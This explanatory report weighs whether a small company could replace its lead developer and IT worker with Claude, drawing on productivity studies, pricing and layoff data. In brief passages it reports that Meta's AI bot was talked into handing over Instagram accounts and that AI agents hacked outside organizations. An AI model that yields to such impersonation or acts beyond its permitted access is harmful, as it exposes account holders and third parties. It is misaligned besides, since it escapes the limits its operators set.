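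Agents are weaker where a task needs judgment and has no answer to check against. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap is closing, since METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Designing tests for AI is very different from choosing a database for a small company, but OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on real work from its employees than on METR's original tasks, and a lead developer's work is more like that real work.

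### How much more developers get done

The result of METR's first trial of developers' productivity, which people often cite as evidence that AI slows programmers down, is now out of date. From February to June 2025, experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with it. METR (2026) reported in February that, in a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

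METR doesn't trust those estimates either and thinks they are probably too low. Many developers refused to join the study because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which would have shown the largest gains.

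Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The figures differ partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that nobody needed. Even the lower figures may be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, and METR's own employees, who know about that finding, reported the smallest gains in the survey.

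DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, found a far smaller effect in early 2026. Developers reported that AI saved them 3.9 hours a week, so it would take about ten of them to free up one full-time job. If AI instead doubles what a developer produces, one remaining developer could cover for the one who left. These estimates are too far apart to show whether the poster's company could manage with fewer developers. They also all describe people who can program, so they don't apply to a company that has dismissed its last developer.

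The company's other employees might direct Claude instead, and some evidence suggests they could. Among the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied and that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software occupations showed firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 29% of those run by people in other occupations. Managers did slightly better than the software workers, though perhaps partly because they were more likely to confirm in writing that they had got what they wanted.

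Knowing the problem mattered more than working in software. When the person seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone from intermediate to expert. When something went wrong, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure without any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. A payroll clerk who knows exactly what the bank's file should contain might therefore direct the repair quite well, but would be a novice at restoring a server.

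This is the best evidence that a company could do without a lead developer, but it has a large gap because the researchers couldn't see what happened after a session ended, including whether anyone used the code or whether it failed a month later. People also choose what to ask Claude for, so a clerk may ask for a spreadsheet tool while a developer would ask for a change to the payment system. The researchers compared similar kinds of tasks when they studied expertise, which helps, but an AI model made those classifications too.

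### Anthropic's study of its own employees

In an October 2026 study, Wilmers and colleagues examined what happens when a company hands as much work as possible to Claude. They used personnel records, calendars, workplace messages, hiring managers' notes and data on agent use, and interviewed 17 employees.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the researchers calculated the ratio of six agent hours to each employee hour by dividing the running time of sessions that employees directed by the company's total employee hours, assuming a 40-hour week. At that ratio, an employee would be responsible for 240 hours of agents' work a week. The ratio excludes agents that run entirely on their own.

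Six agent hours are worth less than six hours of a colleague's work. The researchers excluded waits of more than 30 minutes, but the hours may still include shorter waits. That could matter a lot, because *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. An agent can also run for an hour and produce something its user throws away.

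Output per person is more informative, and it rose by very different amounts across jobs. Dominguez reports that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits, or saved changes to code, as in December 2025. Legal employees handled 3.1 times as many contracts, and there were 1.7 times as many deals per salesperson and 1.4 times as many hires per recruiter. Dominguez trusts the commit figure the least, understandably, since an agent can divide the same work into many small changes.

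Anthropic was also growing quickly, which could have raised output without agents. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who kept their old tools. Output jumped after adoption, and engineers removed or reversed agent-written code at the same rate as handwritten code, which is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply worse. But the engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt the agents, and the researchers caution that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or more benefit to the business.

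The limit on human attention is tightest in technical work. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that an engineer or researcher at Anthropic would need 424 hours a week to read everything the agents wrote, and a week has only 168. Employees therefore have agents check other agents' work, and the share of sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. At the poster's company, the hours someone spent checking Claude's work would be part of the cost of the replacement.

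Outside researchers have questioned Anthropic's motives and the study's measures. Anthropic sells Claude and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the study. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study was written from the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and lacked an independent assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026). Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to give software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Hochstein objects that the study leaves out whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

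Anthropic's heavy use of Claude-written code also depends on "an enormous amount of reviewing, testing, and incident ownership", according to The State of AI. A small company that has just dismissed its lead developer has lost much of its capacity to do this work.

The study's findings on hiring don't fit the Reddit story well. Juniors have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires, and the company has been looking for people with judgment who can work independently. Hochstein takes this to mean that agents can replace juniors at well-defined tasks but can't yet replace the judgment of senior engineers. If so, a company that wanted to save money with Claude would usually do better to keep its lead developer than a junior one. It might still dismiss the lead developer because the lead's salary is the largest, or because it has no juniors.

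People at the 58 companies that Anthropic studied often got the most out of AI when they changed who did what to make room for it. Someone at the poster's company would have had to plan such a change, and the lead developer was an obvious candidate.

### When agents make mistakes

Meta failed embarrassingly at account recovery, one of the most ordinary IT tasks. According to Gergely, anyone could take over an Instagram account, including Barack Obama's, by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address. This happened after Meta had laid off about a tenth of its staff and moved many engineers to AI training. Gergely connects the two, but understaffing may not have been the cause.

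A small company could make the same mistake. Someone pretending to be the finance director might email IT from a private address, claim to have lost their phone and ask for a new password. An IT worker who has known the director for years would recognize her voice on the phone, or find the request odd. Claude can follow a rule that requires a call to a known number, but only if the company has written one and Claude can't bypass it.

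Agents can also cause harm outside the company that uses them. The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after AI agents hacked outside organizations, Bot Mutiny reported. An agent doing a small company's IT work needs far less freedom than those agents had. It could, for example, work on a test copy of the payroll system, without access to the bank or the ability to delete backups. But someone has to set those limits and notice when a hurried colleague removes one to get a job done, and this is normally the work of IT staff.

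Nights and holidays are harder to cover. Gergely reckons that a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers, so if the poster and the lead developer were the whole team, the company was already relying on their goodwill. Claude is available at night and may be able to restart a failed server, but the company would have to either let it do so without approval or wake someone to decide.

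## What a subscription costs beside two salaries

Two Claude seats with generous limits cost $3,000 a year, while two IT employees in the United States could easily cost $280,000, so the subscription price barely affects whether replacing the employees saves money. The hours colleagues spend directing and checking Claude matter far more, as do usage charges if the company runs agents all day.

### Anthropic's plans and prices

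In December 2026 Anthropic offered these paid plans, at US prices before tax:

| Plan | Monthly price | Included use | Usage charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20, or $200 for a whole year | The basic paid allowance | Only if the user buys credits |
| Max | $100 | 5 times Pro | Only if the user buys credits |
| Ultra | $200 | 10 times Pro per week | Only if the user buys credits |
| Team, Standard seat | $25, or $20 with yearly payment | 1.25 times Pro per session | Only if the company turns on credits |
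| Team, Premium seat | $125, or $100 with yearly payment | 6.25 times Pro per session | Only if the company turns on credits |
| Enterprise | A fee per seat, payable yearly | None | All use, from the first token |

The first three, from Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*, are for individuals. A company with two to 150 users can buy Team seats. According to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*, one user can't pass unused capacity to another.

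Most of these plans have a usage limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. Anthropic states these limits as multiples of the Pro plan's usage, not as hours of work, and users reach them faster with long conversations, large files and stronger models. A buyer has to try a plan to find out whether it lasts through a day of programming.

The plan names can help date an invoice. On 30 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that Anthropic was renaming Max 5x to Max and Max 20x to Ultra, at the same prices. An invoice from early October for an "Ultra" plan would be suspect.

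A Team plan user who reaches a limit has to wait for it to reset unless the company has turned on usage credits. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* explains that an account owner buys credits in advance and can set a monthly maximum. If the dismissed IT worker was the only owner and nobody took over that role, the company might not discover that no one in the office can buy more credits until it needs them.

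On the Enterprise plan, the seat fee covers only access, and the company pays separately for every token. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists a minimum of 20 seats for online purchases and 50 for purchases through the sales team. If the poster's employer is small, its "Anthropic subscription" was more likely a few Team seats or an individual plan on the owner's credit card.

Usage charges depend on the model. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells for long coding tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much and Claude Sonnet 5.5 half as much. In Anthropic's example, Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 in an hour of coding, which costs 58 cents, including eight cents for running the session.

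Real bills are much higher. Anthropic reports that Claude Code costs its corporate customers an average of about $13 per developer per day of use, enough for 22 of those sample hours. One reason is that the agent rereads the whole conversation with every request, although the reread text is billed at a reduced rate. A one-line question at the end of a long session can therefore cost much more than the same question at the start.

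### How much the company would save

The yearly saving is:

**full employment cost of the two jobs − seats − usage charges − (supervision hours × hourly cost) − expected cost of failures − one-off costs**

Full employment cost means salary plus payroll taxes, benefits and overheads. The expected yearly cost of failures is the chance of a serious failure in a year multiplied by what that failure would cost.

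The salaries here are round assumptions for the United States, not official averages. If the lead developer earns $125,000, the IT worker earns $90,000, and taxes, benefits and overheads add 30%, the two jobs cost about $280,000 a year, the same as in the example of the invented firm that lost its biggest client. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that averages $70 an hour. Two further assumptions are that the colleagues who supervise Claude also cost $70 an hour, and that the company pays each dismissed employee three months' salary, $53,750 in all.

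In the light case, the company's software rarely changes. Two colleagues have Premium seats, stay within their usage limits and together spend five hours a week supervising Claude, for 50 weeks a year. Assume a 10% chance each year of a failure that costs the company $100,000, for example by losing it a customer or requiring several weeks of emergency consultants.

In the heavy case, the company sells software that changes daily. The two colleagues have the same seats, but each also incurs $1,500 a month in usage charges, and together they spend 30 hours a week supervising Claude. The chance of the $100,000 failure rises to 25% because Claude is making many more changes.

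Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported the $1,500 limit, which Uber set per employee per month for each AI coding tool. That is well above ordinary use. In Anthropic's figures, 90% of users stay under $30 a day, or about $630 in a month with 21 working days. But Anthropic estimates that teams of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session. At that rate, its average user would cost about $1,900 a month.

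| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Full employment cost of two jobs | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| Two Premium seats | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Usage charges | $0 | −$36,000 |
| Supervision | −$17,500 (250 hours) | −$105,000 (1,500 hours) |
| Expected cost of failures | −$10,000 | −$25,000 |
| Severance | −$53,750 | −$53,750 |
| **Saving in the first year** | **$195,750** | **$57,250** |
| **Saving in each later year** | **$249,500** | **$111,000** |

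At these prices, the company would lose money in the first year only if supervision took more than about 61 hours a week with light use, or about 46 with heavy use. Both figures are more than half of the roughly 80 hours a week that the two dismissed employees worked between them.

But if nobody left on staff can judge Claude's work, the company may have to hire a contractor who can. If the contractor charges $150 an hour, the limits fall to 28 and 22 hours a week. The heavy user, which needs 30 hours, would lose about $63,000 in the first year.

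Supervision is also the easiest cost to overlook, because nobody sends an invoice for it. If the office manager spends Tuesday mornings checking Claude's work, the payroll stays the same while her own work piles up. An owner who checks it in the evenings may count that time as free. Either company could sincerely report saving more than $270,000 a year while leaving out the largest cost of the replacement.

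Whether the company saves money could also depend on the country, which the Reddit account doesn't name. Suppose the two jobs together cost $60,000 in a country with lower wages, or $15 an hour, and Anthropic charges the same as in the United States. Light use would still save most of the money. With heavy use, the seats and usage charges would cost $39,000 and supervision $22,500, leaving the company $1,500 worse off before counting any failure or severance.

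### Why some companies pay so much more

Most companies spend little on AI. According to Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, the median US business in an index by Ramp, a company that manages business spending, paid $11.95 per employee in July 2026, while the median among the top 1% was $7,400. At $11.95 per employee a month, a company of 20 people would spend about $2,900 a year, close to the price of two Premium seats.

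SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports a similar spread in what Ramp's customers spend per employee each year, from $136 at the median to about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and almost $90,000 at the 99th. Ramp's customers use more technology than most companies, so the typical business probably spends less than that median. But if each of the two supervisors in the heavy case spent $90,000, usage charges would come to $180,000 of the $280,000, and 30 hours a week of supervision would cost more than the remaining $100,000.

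Bills differ this much largely because an autonomous coding agent can generate thousands of requests a day, while a person might send Claude a few hundred. That volume makes flat subscriptions expensive for the seller. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed subscribers to use outside agent tools such as OpenClaw again, but charged that use to a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. A company that wanted such a tool to answer employees' IT questions around the clock could no longer rely on the ordinary subscription allowance.

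Even very rich companies have started to limit their employees' use of Claude. In October 2026, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that Microsoft, which had been on course to spend $1 billion on Anthropic's technology during the year, had cut that projection by a third. At Meta, the number of employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to 30,000.

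Microsoft's cloud and AI group also cut its monthly limit on AI spending per employee from $100,000 to about $10,000, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Microsoft cut employee use of Anthropic's Claude AI*, a short summary of another outlet's story. Two employees spending at the old limit would have used up the $280,000 in about six weeks. At the new limit, they could still spend about $240,000 a year.

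But few people spend that much. TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026) reported that many Microsoft engineers used between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens a month. Uber's limit falls within that range, so it is a better guide to heavy use than the most a Microsoft employee could spend.

These cuts are also weak evidence that Claude costs more than it is worth, because Microsoft and Meta had reasons to prefer their own tools whatever Claude cost. Microsoft steered its engineers toward GitHub Copilot, its own coding tool, and Meta moved its employees mostly to Muse Code and another in-house product. A small company with no in-house tool doesn't have those reasons to switch.

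A company on a Team plan also faces less risk of an unexpectedly large bill. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on employees' Claude licenses (*AI sticker shock hits corporate America*, 2026). The client is anonymous, so the figure is hard to check. On a Team plan, forgetting to set a limit wouldn't be enough to run up such a bill, because use stops at the seat's allowance unless someone turns on credits.

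In other ways, a small company could do worse than a large one. It has little power to negotiate a discount. An employee who directs enough agents to cover two former jobs may also use far more tokens than a Microsoft engineer who still writes some code by hand. The company may also struggle to predict its bill. Kanchwala cites a survey of nearly 400 businesses in which only 11% could accurately forecast their AI spending.

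### Depending on Anthropic

A company that replaces two employees with Claude depends on Anthropic instead. Employees can also leave or demand a raise, but they rarely do so on the same day, and one can often cover for the other.

Lower token prices don't guarantee a lower bill. Anthropic charges $15 per million tokens read for Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, and $4 for Opus 5.5. Yet Claude Code's average daily cost per developer has more than doubled, from $6 in the mid-2025 version of Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* to about $13 now. People evidently gave Claude Code more to do. The bill for the company in the Reddit story could also rise if Claude first handled only the two employees' routine work and then took on projects they never had time for.

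Anthropic can also change what it charges for. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* that in April 2026 the company began replacing fixed prices for enterprise seats with a smaller seat fee plus a charge for every token. Existing customers moved to the new system when they renewed, and had to commit to a minimum monthly amount. Team seats still include an allowance, but Anthropic reserves the right to change those prices and plans too, and a company that has dismissed its lead developer would find it hard to refuse new terms.

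Losing access could be worse than paying more. Gergely reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had banned corporate accounts without warning and that a developer paying $20 a month had lost Claude Code within days of subscribing. He suspected that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold. Anthropic then rented a large data center from Elon Musk's SpaceX and doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, so the shortage may have eased.

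Anthropic writes in *What is the Max plan?* that it doesn't guarantee uninterrupted service and may add further limits at its discretion. The damage from an interruption would depend on who is left at the office. If Claude went down before the bank's four o'clock deadline, a developer could repair the payroll export by hand, but the clerk couldn't.

A sensible company would keep its code and written instructions outside its Claude account and have a second coding agent ready. That needn't be expensive. During the dispute over Anthropic's limits in May, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its rival to Claude Code. But someone would have to connect the second agent to the company's systems and test it before an emergency, the kind of job the IT worker used to do.

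### Rehiring, and cuts that lasted

This calculation assumes that the company never refills the two jobs. If it refilled them after a year, it might pay a recruiter 20% of the two salaries, or $43,000. If the new employees then did half as much as their predecessors for three months while they learned the systems, the lost work would cost another $35,000. The light user would still be about $118,000 ahead, so even a replacement that failed within a year could have saved money. The heavy user would have lost about $21,000.

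Klarna's own figures show little of the reversal on AI often attributed to it. The usual story is that the Swedish payments company cut customer service staff in favor of AI and then rehired for the same roles. Joshua Wöhle, who runs an AI training company, has contrasted Klarna with Ikea, which he praised for retraining employees.

Klarna denied this to Fortune, saying that outside contractors handle its customer service, so it had laid off no employees (Lichtenberg, 2025, *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff*). Its AI assistant had reduced the work by the equivalent of 700 full-time agents, from about 3,000 to 2,300, and the contractors had moved those people to other clients. The number later fell to 2,200. Klarna said its contractor had rehired only two people, for a trial that combined AI with highly trained human support.

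Klarna has an interest in presenting the change as a success, and Wöhle sells the training he recommends. But if Klarna's numbers are right, AI still does nearly all the work it took over. Klarna pays its contractors by the volume of work, so it could also have reversed the change fairly easily by ordering more, whereas a small company can't get back a lead developer who has taken another job.

IgniteTech, a business software company, made a much larger cut and stands by it. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, decided in early 2023 that AI threatened the company's existence. He devoted 20% of payroll to training and had everyone spend Mondays working only on AI projects. Many employees, especially technical staff, resisted, often by pointing out what AI couldn't do. Within a year the company had replaced nearly 80% of its staff, according to headcount figures that Fortune reviewed.

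Vaughan said he would do it again, though he doesn't recommend it to others. By his account, IgniteTech finished 2024 with operating earnings of nearly 75% of revenue, bought another company, and could build a product ready for customers in as little as four days. He gave no earlier profit figure for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the new staff contributed.

IgniteTech replaced its employees with other people, whom it called "AI innovation specialists", rather than with a subscription, and by early 2026 Vaughan said that headcount was growing. His experience is evidence that a company can do well after dismissing people who won't use AI, but it is much weaker evidence for dismissing a lead developer and hiring nobody.

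## How common such job losses are

US employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026. But companies don't announce most layoffs, so that share is a poor guide to how often a small firm dismisses two people because of Claude. Payroll records, job advertisements and surveys are more useful, and they suggest that AI has so far reduced the hiring of beginners more than it has caused experienced staff to lose their jobs. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, and the poster's employer may be in another country.

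### Counting layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work. When an employer announces job cuts, Challenger records the number and the employer's stated reason. *Human Resources Director* points out that these stated reasons are not an independent measure of what drove each cut. AI washing therefore inflates the count of AI-related cuts, and the count misses cuts that were made because of AI but announced only as "restructuring".

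Challenger's count would probably miss a two-person cut. According to a guide to the report from CME Group, which operates financial exchanges, Challenger uses mass-layoff data from state labor departments and leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches over a longer time. Even if a manager told both employees in the Reddit story that Claude was taking over, Challenger could count them only if the company also announced it publicly, and few small companies issue a press release when two people leave.

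The count also jumps from month to month, because one large employer can add thousands of jobs to it. The totals in the table come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures for 2025 come from BenefitsPRO (2025), those for May and October 2026 from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and those for November and the year to date from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The shares are the AI figures divided by the totals.

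| Period | All announced US job cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

May and November together account for 42% of the year's AI cuts. October, when the Reddit post appeared, had the fewest of any month. The story would seem very unusual compared with October's number but ordinary compared with May's.

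AI's share rose from 5% to 21% partly because employers announced far fewer cuts overall. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have been 12% of it. Some of the announced cuts also haven't happened yet. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group warns that Challenger's count doesn't separate immediate layoffs from distant ones, or layoffs from jobs that disappear as people leave voluntarily.

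Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total since 2023, without November, is about 193,000, which is within 8% of Goldman's. That agreement isn't very reassuring, because Goldman's count also includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. Faisal (2026) writes in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it counts them.

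### AI's share of all US layoffs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how many people US employers lay off or dismiss each month, whether or not anyone announces it. Its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) gives 1.7 million for September and 1.6 million for October. The figure for March was 1.9 million. If other months were similar, employers laid off or dismissed between 67 million and 80 million people in the 42 months that Goldman's count covers. The 208,000 would be about 0.3% of them.

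That comparison is rough because the bureau's figures include people dismissed for misconduct. It also reflects how few job cuts employers announce. The 43,994 they announced in October equaled less than 3% of that month's layoffs and dismissals. If the poster and the lead developer worked in the United States, their job losses were probably among those that went unannounced, and no public count records whether AI was the reason for those.

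Asking laid-off people avoids this problem because it also reaches employees of small companies. The polling company Gallup did so early in 2026. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* reports that only 1% of people who were out of work because of a layoff named AI or automation as the main reason when they described it in their own words. Far more suspected AI in the survey that CPA Practice Advisor reported, but a worker can believe that AI played some part and still call the main reason a reorganization. James and Pendell accept that AI may have influenced some layoffs that workers put down to reasons such as "cost-cutting".

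Even 1% could be more than the announcements suggest. One percent of the bureau's monthly figures is at least 16,000 people, while Goldman's count averages about 5,000 a month. But Gallup's survey included 660 laid-off workers, so its 1% is about seven people, and a few different answers would have changed the estimate a lot. Gallup also surveyed them before the record number of AI cuts in May.

### Developers and IT staff

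The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In July, unemployment was 2.8% in technology occupations and 4.3% nationally, according to CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026). The article relied on an analysis by CompTIA, which sells IT training and certifications. CompTIA had put the technology rate at 4% in November 2025.

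The July unemployment rate is less encouraging than it looks. Unemployment in technology occupations fell slightly that month, but employment in them fell too, by about 26,000. Unless the monthly estimates were off, some workers must have moved to other occupations, retired or stopped looking for work, and none of them would be counted as unemployed technology workers. CBINEWS took the figures to mean that many displaced workers were finding new positions quickly, but people who found new technology jobs would have kept employment in those occupations up.

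The rate also combines developers, support technicians and all other technology workers, so plentiful work for one group could hide a shortage for another. Job advertisements allow a separate look at the two occupations.

Demand for software developers has partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US job advertisements for developers rose almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025 and June 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell 7%. Developer advertisements were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. In CompTIA's July figures, developers had the most advertisements of any technology job, at 46,082.

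The evidence on IT support and administration is thinner and more mixed. In July, CompTIA counted 24,370 advertisements for technical support specialists and 34,454 for systems engineers, though not every systems engineer runs an office's computers. CIO Dive reported that advertisements for IT systems work fell more than 9% in the year to October 2025. Conditions seem to have improved since then. CompTIA's Seth Robinson described demand for support and infrastructure jobs as strong in July, and CompTIA (2026) found that employers' demand for technology workers reached a three-year high in September, with increases across many occupations. If the poster did IT support, there is less reason to be confident about their prospects than about the lead developer's.

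Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts through November, 16% more than a year earlier and more than any other industry. These cuts are consistent with low unemployment among technology workers because many developers and most IT staff work for banks, hospitals, manufacturers and other employers outside the industry, and technology companies also dismiss salespeople and recruiters. Layoffs at technology companies therefore may have little to do with the job market for someone who runs the computers at a furniture company.

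### Beginners and experienced workers

The best-known study of AI's effect on employment by age is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. Using monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company, they sorted occupations by how much of the work AI can do and compared changes in each age group's employment since late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, which include software development, fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

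The researchers calculated the 13% after allowing for changes that affected each employer as a whole. For example, a company that lost its biggest client and cut every department equally wouldn't have contributed to it. This makes ordinary business trouble a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out causes that mainly hurt young people in those occupations, such as a correction after technology companies hired too many beginners. The Indeed Hiring Lab notes that job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI began falling before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

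The gap seems to have grown. Faisal reports that an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below its expected level. Goldman's economists found that unemployment among young technology workers had risen above the rate for technology workers overall.

All of this could happen without employers dismissing young people. A company that stops hiring graduates will have nobody aged 22 to 25 within four years, even if it never lays anyone off, because its youngest employees get older. Goldman's estimate of AI's net effect in June was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, about twice the average number of layoffs in its tally. Slower hiring may also explain this difference, but the comparison is only suggestive because the first figure is a model's estimate and the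 second is a count of announcements.

Some research has found little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development and IT support, to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2%. At Yale's Budget Lab, Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025) compared how quickly the mix of US occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed after the arrival of computers and the internet, and found no sign of unusual disruption.

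These results can be consistent with the Stanford study, because a loss of young workers in a few occupations would barely change the national mix of jobs. The Danish records end in 2024, when companies had chatbots but few had agents that could finish a day's programming, so they are weak evidence about what happened at one company in October 2026. But as recently as October, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market research firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse.

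On this evidence, it is unusual for a long-serving lead developer to lose a job to AI. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in developer job advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic's own hiring has also shifted away from juniors. But averages can hide many cases like the poster's. If some US companies dismissed 50,000 experienced developers in a year and others hired 60,000, the payroll records would show growth even if all 50,000 had lost their jobs to Claude.

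Experienced workers may also lose more when they are laid off. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that, among people displaced from jobs exposed to AI, Goldman found those aged 35 and over were the worst affected and took about five weeks longer to find work. At the assumed salaries of $125,000 and $90,000, five extra weeks without work would cost the lead developer about $12,000 and the IT worker about $8,700.

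### Gallup's finding about workers who use AI

The popular advice that workers who learn to use AI are safer from layoffs also comes from Gallup's survey of more than 23,000 US workers in February 2026. Technology workers who used AI at least monthly had an estimated 6% likelihood of being laid off, compared with 18% for those who used it less often, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026).

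The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* explains that Gallup got these numbers by asking employed and laid-off people how often they used AI at work, then using a statistical model to relate their answers and their industry to the likelihood of job loss. Across the whole workforce, the link between AI use and layoffs persisted after Gallup controlled for age, education, industry and the time since the layoff. But Gallup didn't assign anyone to use AI, and people who use it differ from those who don't in ways that affect layoffs. For example, a developer may use Claude every day while a technician who replaces broken laptops has little use for it. If the company closes its repair desk, the technician would lose the job even after learning to use Claude.

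The comparison also depends on who was still unemployed in February. Imagine 100 technology workers who use AI and 100 who don't, with 18 layoffs in each group. If 12 of the dismissed AI users have found new jobs by the time of the survey and none of the dismissed non-users have, a pollster will find 6 unemployed AI users and 18 unemployed non-users. These match Gallup's percentages, even though AI use made no difference to who lost a job. The example is extreme, but a smaller difference in how fast people found work would explain part of the gap.

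The 18% and 6% figures are also uncertain. Technology workers made up 13% of the laid-off people in the survey, which suggests that both figures are based on fewer than 90 technology workers.

Using AI may still help an individual keep a job without reducing the number of layoffs. If Claude lets three developers do the work of four, a manager might dismiss the one who uses it least. If all four used it equally, the manager would still dismiss someone. When a company closes a two-person team, as the poster's company may have done, being the better AI user does not protect either person's job. The lead developer may well have been the person who showed the company what Claude could do.

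### Whether cheaper software creates jobs for developers

There is a serious argument that AI will increase demand for developers, including at small companies. Suppose a furniture maker that has never employed a developer wants its own stock-control system. A developer would need 1,000 hours to build it, which at $70 an hour comes to $70,000. The system would save the company only $50,000, so the owner drops the idea. If AI halves the hours, the price falls to $35,000, so the project makes sense and the company has 500 hours of work for a developer.

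But a company that would have bought the system at the old price now also needs 500 fewer hours. Total work for developers grows only if there is more than one new project for every old one. If AI multiplies developers' productivity, companies need more developers only if demand for software grows by a larger factor. It is plausible that demand would double at a furniture maker with a long list of postponed ideas, but much less so at a company whose software already does everything it needs.

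The recovery in job advertisements for developers is the best evidence for the argument. It began around the time Claude Code came out, and Indeed Hiring Lab found that the occupations most exposed to AI generally had the largest increases over the past year, after the largest falls since 2022. Fortune (2026) reported that Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, made the same point at a conference. The headline finding of CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) also fits the argument, which predicts that ordinary companies will start hiring technology workers.

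The same evidence has other explanations. Developer advertisements had fallen so far that some recovery was likely anyway, and Indeed Hiring Lab cautions that the timing doesn't prove that AI caused it. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase, so some of the new demand may come from companies building AI products rather than from small firms that can finally afford a stock-control system. Advertisements also don't show how many people were hired. Goldman's comparison of industries suggests the opposite effect, since those that use more AI have had weaker job growth and higher unemployment.

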